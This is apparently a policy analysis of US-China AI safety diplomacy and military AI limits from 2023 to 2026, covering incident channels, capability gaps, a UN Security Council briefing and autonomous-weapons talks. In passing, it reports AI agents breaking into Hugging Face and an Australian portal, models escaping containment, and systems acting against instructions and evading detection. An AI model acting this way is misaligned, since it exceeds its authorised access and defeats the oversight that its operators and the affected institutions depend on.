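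Other proposals go further than Sheehan's plan. Some American specialists have suggested in unofficial meetings that both countries eventually build a shutdown mechanism into their frontier systems, and Sun Chenghao wants red lines. U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Unless China followed at once, her proposal would have the United States slow down first, the outcome the administration most wants to avoid.

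The case for binding limits is that self-interest may not be enough. A government that weighs only its own security will accept some risks that fall mainly on other countries, and more of them when it fears losing. A binding limit could rule out those risks, but it would need verification, and both governments guard the details of their models too closely to allow that now. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough as the technology advances. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and would start with exchanges that each side could stop without much loss.

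### How other countries see a two-power arrangement

Trump describes the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. Many governments accept that the two are far ahead but do not want them to settle the rules between themselves. The Swiss president's appeal to smaller nations in February reflected this concern. Norway and Finland launched their call for mandatory testing the day after the New York talks, without American or Chinese support. The appeal and the call are both about AI governance in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what other governments think of the US-China talks.

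Other countries would benefit if the channel prevented a conflict between the two largest military powers, or if shared testing methods made widely used models safer. But they might not receive any warnings. Under Triolo's threshold, an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese portal would trigger an alert to Beijing, but the arrangement would not cover a break-in at an Australian portal. The two governments could also agree on definitions and tests that suited their own companies and that other countries would then find hard to change.

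Chinese worries about appearing to form a "G2" give Beijing a reason to share some of the results with other countries, but Washington would probably resist sharing them through the UN. A technical route might be easier. If the American and Chinese offices adopted a shared reporting format like the one Costa Rica has proposed, they could pass a warning to a third country without first agreeing on who should govern AI.

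## Whether concern about safety follows the danger or the competitive position

Governments took dangerous AI more seriously in 2026. That same year, AI agents broke into outside computer systems and Chinese models came close to the best American ones. Either development could explain the change, and so could domestic politics.

If danger drives concern about safety, all governments should respond to a serious incident, including those with no AI industry to protect. If competitive position drives it, a government's interest in limits should change as it pulls ahead or falls behind, even without an incident. If domestic politics drives it, policy should change after elections and lobbying, and different leaders should respond differently to the same danger.

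Competitive position is the hardest of these explanations to test because it can lead to opposite predictions. A country with a small lead might want limits to stop its rival from overtaking it, or might reject them because any delay could let the rival catch up. A country that is behind would gain from a cap on capability but lose from rules that keep every country where it is.

### Five events and the responses

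| Event | Washington | Beijing | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Before: warned the Security Council against using AI to censor people. After: opened a safety institute and held talks with China | Before: told the Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". After: a standards committee told companies to be wary of models that can deceive people or copy themselves | Britain. Before: called the Council's first meeting on AI. After: opened a testing institute |
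| Trump takes office and DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Before: Biden agreed with Xi to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. After: Trump rescinded Biden's AI order and refused to sign the Paris statement | Before: did not sign the Seoul leaders' declaration. After: signed in Paris, presented its safety network there and discussed risk monitoring in the Politburo | South Korea. Before: hosted the Seoul summit. After: signed in Paris and advised public employees to stop using DeepSeek |
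| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before: Kratsios criticised policies built around speculative risks. After: Trump agreed to talks with China and signed a voluntary testing order | Before: Xi warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies. After: agreed to the talks | Singapore. Before: worked on common testing methods. After: told operators of critical services to reassess AI threats |
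| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Before: had set up voluntary early access to new models. After: proposed incident alerts to China | Before: had agreed to talks on AI. After: a standards committee covered reports of models breaking out of containment | Australia. Before: had a safety institute but no AI regulator. After: disclosed a breach of its own and proposed penalties for developers |
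| Calls to slow development, September 2026 | Before: opposed global rules. After: Trump refused to "stifle" AI but agreed on an incident channel with Xi | Before: Xi had asked for AI to stay under human control. After: condemned "fearmongering" but agreed on the channel | France. Before: played down safety at its 2025 summit. After: led a Security Council meeting on frontier risks |

Governments met at Bletchley in response to what new models could do and what scientists expected of later ones, without a serious accident to prompt them. This counts against the idea that only incidents move governments, but concern may still follow danger, since expected danger can move them too.

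The events of January 2025 are the clearest evidence that domestic politics affects a government's concern about safety. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its low-cost R1 model on 20 January, according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*. Trump took office the same day and rescinded Biden's order within hours. That was too soon for R1 to be the reason, and the danger from AI had not fallen either. R1 may have influenced what the administration did next, since Vance used part of his Paris speech three weeks later to accuse authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed "drawing ideological lines".

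Mythos changed policy within a single American administration, which had dismissed speculative risks in February but was drafting a testing order by May. Danger explains that timing better than anything else. Lobbying then helped shape the order, as worries in industry and the White House contributed to cutting the review period from 90 days to 30.

Rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout. On 23 April the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). A day later, a Treasury official said that AI safety and threats from non-state actors would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi, according to Geopolitechs.

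Singapore is a useful comparison because it has no leading developer to defend. After Mythos, its cybersecurity agency sent formal notices asking the boards and senior managers of critical services to reconsider the threat from AI-driven attacks. Australia, which also has no frontier developer, went further and proposed binding duties and penalties, but it did so after an OpenAI agent had entered one of its government portals. Ministers probably worry more about a break-in they have to explain to their own voters than about one at a company abroad.

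*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes security measures that the United States and China took against each other's products in the summer of 2026. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. These measures may address real weaknesses, but they also favour domestic suppliers, so they are poor evidence of whether safety or competition was the first motive.

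### How far behind China is

Most published estimates from the spring of 2026 put the leading Chinese models between six months and a year behind the American ones. Geopolitechs collected them in May:

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the American testing centre, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About eight months |
| Epoch AI, a research group, by May 2026 | Chinese and American models on average | About seven months, varying by model |
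| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | The top-ranked model, from Anthropic, and the best Chinese one | About 2.7% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by May 2026 | Chinese systems and Mythos | Six to twelve months |
| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, by May 2026 | Leading Chinese and American companies | About six months |

The percentage is the difference between the models' scores, while the lag is the number of months a Chinese model needs to reach a level that an American one has already reached. The percentage looks much smaller than the lag, but the difference in scores can be tiny even when the lag is long if the test is too easy to separate the models.

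The size of the best American model's lead depends on the task. On LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, it led by 27.7 points on the Elo rating scale in May, which means it should win about 54% of comparisons. On expert tasks it led by 46.3 points, or about 57%. Ordinary users would hardly notice either gap, but an attacker who needs a model to finish a long and difficult job might.

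These estimates predate Kimi K3, the open-weight model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Xiao writes that its closeness to American models shocked Silicon Valley. It also intensified a debate in Washington over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

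If the agencies are right, a delay for safety testing would shorten the American lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese companies that depend on copying new American models would slow down too.

Political leaders do not necessarily act on the best estimates. Trump said at the UN in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he believes that, an explanation of US concern about safety based on competitive position has to assume a large lead, whatever the researchers have measured.

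### Does Washington seek limits when its lead is small?

Some Chinese observers suspect that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. The revival of talks in 2026 fits that view.

The two previous years do not fit this pattern. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) wrote that most Chinese language models lagged "quite a bit behind", although Moonshot's Kimi could match GPT-4 under certain conditions. If concern about safety followed competitive position, the United States should have relied on pressure alone. It restricted China's access to chips, but it also signed the Bletchley declaration with China and met Chinese officials in Geneva.

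The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2025, and Stanford's index records that they have repeatedly traded places at the top since then. If the Chinese observers were right, this should have made Washington more interested in talks, but Geopolitechs describes the new administration as relatively cold towards them. The change of president explains this better than the narrower gap does.

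In 2026, Washington also kept up the pressure while negotiating, agreeing to talks in May and tightening its chip controls in November. The Chinese observers' claim would be stronger if they limited it to 2026 and said that a small lead makes it riskier for Washington to slow down alone.

### Did Beijing's concern grow as its models improved?

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links China's concern about safety to its competitive position. She writes in DigiChina that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Leaders mentioned safety at the end of their speeches or in a brief list of governance topics. In July 2026 Xi gave it a prominent place, a few days after discussing it at some length at a national science and technology conference.

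Lu explains the change mainly in terms of reputation. In her account, a country that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries, particularly in markets where Chinese and American companies compete for users. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

Chinese concern about AI safety existed well before Chinese models caught up. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, wrote that machines defending a "right to survive" could bring disaster. The 2024 standard on generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, told companies to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for such statements, so their collection shows that the concern existed but not how common it was. It also doesn't contradict Lu, whose claim is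 about how much attention top leaders gave to safety.

The dates partly support her view. The Politburo listed risk monitoring and emergency response in April 2025, three months after R1, and Xi raised loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026. Both came before Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither can have started the change.

But concern might also grow with capability because the models become more dangerous. A government whose companies build weak models has little to fear from them, but models that can find software flaws or act for hours without supervision can cause damage at home. The progress that improves China's competitive position therefore also increases the danger it faces, so timing alone cannot show which of the two explains its concern. Beijing's requirements for its own developers are better evidence than its statements to foreign audiences.

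### Amodei's essay and the replies

Several American developers had called for slower development before Amodei's essay. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Anthropic said in June that slowing down "would likely be a good thing". In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed voluntary slowdowns until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

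Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He said that pacing development globally would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

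The next day Trump played down the calls to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution. His reasoning is about competitive position. A leader who expects the winner to take everything will see a pause as helping the rival, probably whether the lead is large or small.

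On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Two days before the essay appeared, Thorbecke had already written that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster was warning that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

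Amodei proposed the slowdown together with chip restrictions, so China's reply is weak evidence of how it views a slowdown alone. Any Chinese government would have rejected a plan that asked it to cooperate while accepting a permanent disadvantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation with a research centre on China, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to the necessary compute.

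The Finnish and Norwegian call of 21 September is a better test because it was not directed at China and asked for mandatory testing and an international institution. Neither China nor the United States signed it. Beijing may have objected to independent evaluators examining Chinese models, or to joining an initiative it had not helped to write.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more receptive to slowing down. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development and a multilateral framework for managing risks under independent oversight. He reminded governments that Cold War rivals had created ways to avoid nuclear catastrophe. Guterres has no AI industry to defend, though he has an interest in a larger role for the UN.

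### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

France called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September and invited Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

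Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn one another of new weaknesses.

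Amodei began by proposing agreements narrow enough for every state to accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards and for systems that let states assess frontier models. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as promising that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. The published accounts of the briefing do not show him repeating his request for chip restrictions, and this omission made his proposals easier for China to discuss.

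Delangue agreed that companies should disclose incidents but thought unequal access to powerful AI was a greater risk than powerful AI itself. He criticised "fear-based narratives" and defended open-source models. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. All three executives had commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to meet demanding standards, and Hugging Face makes its money from open models.

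Kratsios accepted that the technology was advancing rapidly but said this did not justify a pause or "new global governance structures". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes him as saying the administration had acted to keep the frontier moving "safely and responsibly". A year earlier he had told the Council that existential risk was an ideological fixation, so the incidents of 2026 seem to have changed his tone more than his conclusion.

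China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and asked technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. China could support such regulation without weakening its position much, since it already regulates its own companies and the largest AI developers are American. Fu also called for open-source cooperation, which suits Chinese developers and would make dangerous models harder to control.

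French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, China's state news agency reported. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said the public could not leave its protection to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News. France was behind the United States and China both when it hosted the Paris summit and when it called this meeting, so a change in its competitive position does not easily explain why it gave safety more weight in 2026. Danger is the more likely reason, although a Council presidency also gives a foreign minister an incentive to pick a prominent subject.

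The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) notes that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly that month, compared with five four years earlier. Most of them have no frontier developer, so competition for the lead in AI cannot explain the increase. But many wanted to know who would benefit from AI and who would control it, as well as whether it was dangerous.

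### Acts that would separate concern from positioning

A government worried about AI's dangers and one seeking only a competitive advantage can give the same speech about safety. Observers can tell them apart only by whether they take safety measures that weaken their own competitive position. The leading country would have to delay its own companies' models without waiting for its rival, and a country behind would have to hold back its developers while they are still trying to catch up. A call for global limits from a country that is behind is weak evidence of concern, because the limits would constrain the leader most.

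Chip controls fail this test, because a government that cared nothing about safety might still impose them to hold a rival back.

Washington has come closest to putting safety ahead of its competitive position when restricting individual models. The suspension of Fable 5 kept a leading American product off the market for 18 days, and the government later asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Both steps cost American companies money, but the suspension order was aimed at foreigners, and limiting GPT-5.6 also kept it away from rivals. It would be much stronger evidence of concern about safety if Washington replaced June's voluntary test with a binding one for all American frontier models before China had an equivalent.

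China has more binding AI rules than the United States, but Lu writes that it still places only modest requirements on foundation models. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing faster than the rules, with monthly output of papers rising by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

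Kendra Schaefer expects Beijing to require more testing before release. The extra testing would hurt Chinese AI if it delayed a model like Kimi K3, which won Chinese AI attention and users abroad.

The European Union has gone further in law, but its rules on frontier models mostly burden American companies, so Europe sacrifices less by imposing them than the United States would. Europe would sacrifice more if developers withheld their best models and the EU kept the rules anyway. Britain spends public money on testing every year but was still considering a law on incident reports in 2026. Australia depends on foreign models, so it would be risking its access to them if parliament passed the proposed penalties and kept them after a developer threatened to leave.

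## Whether governments accept limits on military AI

Governments would probably give up more by accepting limits on military AI than by accepting anything they have discussed at the civilian summits. Limits on weapons bind the state itself, whereas rules on frontier models fall first on companies. A government that obeys the limits while its enemy cheats could lose a war.

The civilian forums, including the UN Global Dialogue, mostly do not cover military AI, so a government's signature there is weak evidence of whether it would restrain its own forces. States discuss such limits at separate summits on military AI, in a UN weapons forum in Geneva and in meetings between leaders.

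### Decision support, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Decision-support systems analyse data and suggest targets or plans, and a person then decides. Israel and the United States have used AI-assisted targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian's reporting. It adds that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. At that pace, an officer may approve a strike without time to check the suggestion.

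An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Rules on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems, because a human still gives the order.

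Nuclear command includes the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and transmit their orders. An AI system that only sorts satellite data could not launch a missile, but a false alarm from it might still persuade a president to launch one. A promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision does not remove that danger.

### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. The non-binding declaration calls on states to review the legality of new weapons, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

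The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits the same month, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Around 60 states endorsed a text at each of the first two summits, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and the United States endorsed both. China endorsed the short call to action in The Hague. In Seoul, more than 90 governments attended, and China was one of about 30 that did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* says China endorsed neither text, which is correct only for Seoul.

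Support was much lower at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and that the United States and China declined. Some governments signed later. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 signatories by July, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine.

The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) contains no bans, but it calls for states to test systems, keep records, hold people responsible for decisions and make sure that decision-support systems do not replace human judgement. It also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. States would share information about their policies only where national security allows.

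The Trump administration's dislike of international AI governance explains the American refusal to sign better than military disadvantage does, since Washington had endorsed similar texts under Biden. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates also blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The fall in signatures may reflect concerns about alliances as much as concerns about weapons.

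### Votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all member states, votes, usually in the autumn, before the full Assembly votes in December.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A UN report on states' views |
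| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | A new UN forum for discussion |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements of a possible agreement |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same resolution |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate rules |

The 2023 totals come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the 2024 totals come from a later Human Rights Watch article. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports the 2025 committee vote, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the vote that followed. Committee and full Assembly votes are not directly comparable because attendance differs. Support rose by seven states between the two committee votes, even though the request had become stronger.

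The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

Governments agree less about AI in nuclear command than about military AI in general. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that in 2025 the First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. A more general resolution on military AI got 163 votes. The nuclear resolution was modest, since, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* notes, its wording does not necessarily rule out AI in those systems.

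### The Geneva weapons conference

The UN General Assembly cannot make a treaty binding on states that reject it. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The convention's expert group finished three years of work with a report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report, which Russia then praised. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and whether a system is predictable or its actions traceable.

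The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with that report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected on the first day to observers such as the European Union, which forced delegates into informal sessions, and later demanded changes to unrelated passages. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept.

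Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Brazil's ambassador was less pleased, saying "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

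### Arguments for and against a treaty

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict or control, or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states in September, and Algeria did so for the African states, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Campaigners say these weapons are fairly cheap to make and could spread quickly. That gives countries without advanced forces a reason to want a ban, since armed groups could use the weapons against them.

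Washington prefers voluntary norms and in October proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Several allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, also reportedly resisted a binding law in Geneva. France's position is less clear because it also sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures. Five states voted against the October resolution, but none of these six did. A government can easily support negotiations in New York if it expects Russia to block a treaty in Geneva.

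China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In a 2022 paper for the Geneva experts, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them.

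If a weapon must have all five features before China considers it unacceptable, a ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. Few commanders would choose a weapon they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. China could therefore support a treaty on these terms and keep most of its autonomous weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

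Russia opposes any new law on autonomous weapons. The *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) states that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and does not need to be adapted. The delegate also said that they could be more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes, and that talks in New York would undermine those in Geneva.

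The claim about mistakes may be true for some tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles. But the Red Cross proposal would restrict systems used for such tasks without necessarily banning them, so the claim is a weak argument against a treaty. Russia's preference for Geneva is also less convincing because its delegation obstructed the conference there.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

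Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

The promise not to let a machine decide on a launch was modest, because no leader is likely to want that. It included no inspections and did not say which uses of AI in warning systems or military advice were too dangerous. It still has value because each government has publicly rejected automatic launch and would find it embarrassing to announce such a policy.

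Sun Chenghao's plan would add detailed procedures to this statement and extend it to Britain, France and Russia. According to AI Safety in China, he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so China and the United States would have to agree on which uses to ban. They might, for example, allow AI to sort satellite images but not to recommend a launch.

Britain and France should be the easiest to add, since they made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Russia would be harder. More detailed rules would probably reduce the danger more than extra signatures, but they would require the two militaries to discuss systems they keep secret.

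### The November 2026 understanding

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", according to what Bessent told CNBC the next day. He added that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

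Xinhua's account of the meeting, as quoted by Rediff (2026), is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. The quoted phrase, "ensure that AI remains under human control", does not mention military decisions, and it describes what Xi told Trump rather than what the two men agreed.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. The first part covers any military decision, but the second covers only major actions, so it is unclear whether a single drone strike would count. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target or only that someone switched the weapon on. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or monitor compliance. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer a newspaper's questions about the agreement before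 publication.

Some supporting evidence comes from Geneva, where American delegates said the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. But two days after the Shenzhen meeting, they were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

American military policy could provide better evidence than an interview. Tanner and colleagues note that Trump's June memorandum on national security gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A version that required human approval for major attacks would put Bessent's promise in writing. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. More autonomous weapons would not necessarily break the understanding, but they would make its lack of definitions more important.

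### Why verification is difficult

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change after an inspection. To check the software properly, inspectors would need to see code that might reveal how to defeat the weapon. They would also need to know that the army used the same version in battle.

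Investigators face similar problems after an attack. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved. The army that carried out the attack usually holds the records and could alter or withhold them. The log would also show an operator's approval of a target as a human decision, even if the operator took only two seconds to give it.

Some limits would be easier to check than a general requirement for human control. Outsiders can sometimes establish whether a weapon struck people or only vehicles, and whether it operated outside an agreed area. They would still have trouble proving that a machine had chosen the target.

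The A Coruña text offers weaker measures that do not require access to code, such as visits, joint exercises and arrangements for crisis communication. At that summit, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, highlighted unofficial talks on AI and security between Tsinghua University and Brookings. Such contacts can reduce misunderstandings, but they cannot show that a government is keeping a promise.

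### Whether the most advanced militaries resist most

The votes partly support the claim that the states with the most advanced military AI resist limits most. The United States, Russia and Israel all use AI or autonomous systems in war, and all three voted against negotiations in October 2026. Several allies with large arms industries also resisted a binding treaty. Any ranking of military AI programmes is rough, however, because governments keep much of this work secret.

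Other countries fit this pattern less well. China has one of the largest programmes, but it abstained and was open to a new protocol in Geneva. This may be because it defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a protocol using its definition would restrict it little. Ukraine also supported or was open to a protocol, although its arms industry is developing drone swarms and it is fighting a country that reportedly uses autonomous weapons. Belarus voted no although it is not a leading developer, probably out of loyalty to Russia.

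The United States is the best evidence that military capability alone does not determine whether a government accepts limits on military AI. It already had one of the most advanced military AI programmes when it wrote the Political Declaration and endorsed the texts in The Hague and Seoul, but under Trump it refused to endorse a similar text in A Coruña. Military strength helps explain why the United States resists binding law, but the change of president better explains why it stopped endorsing voluntary texts.
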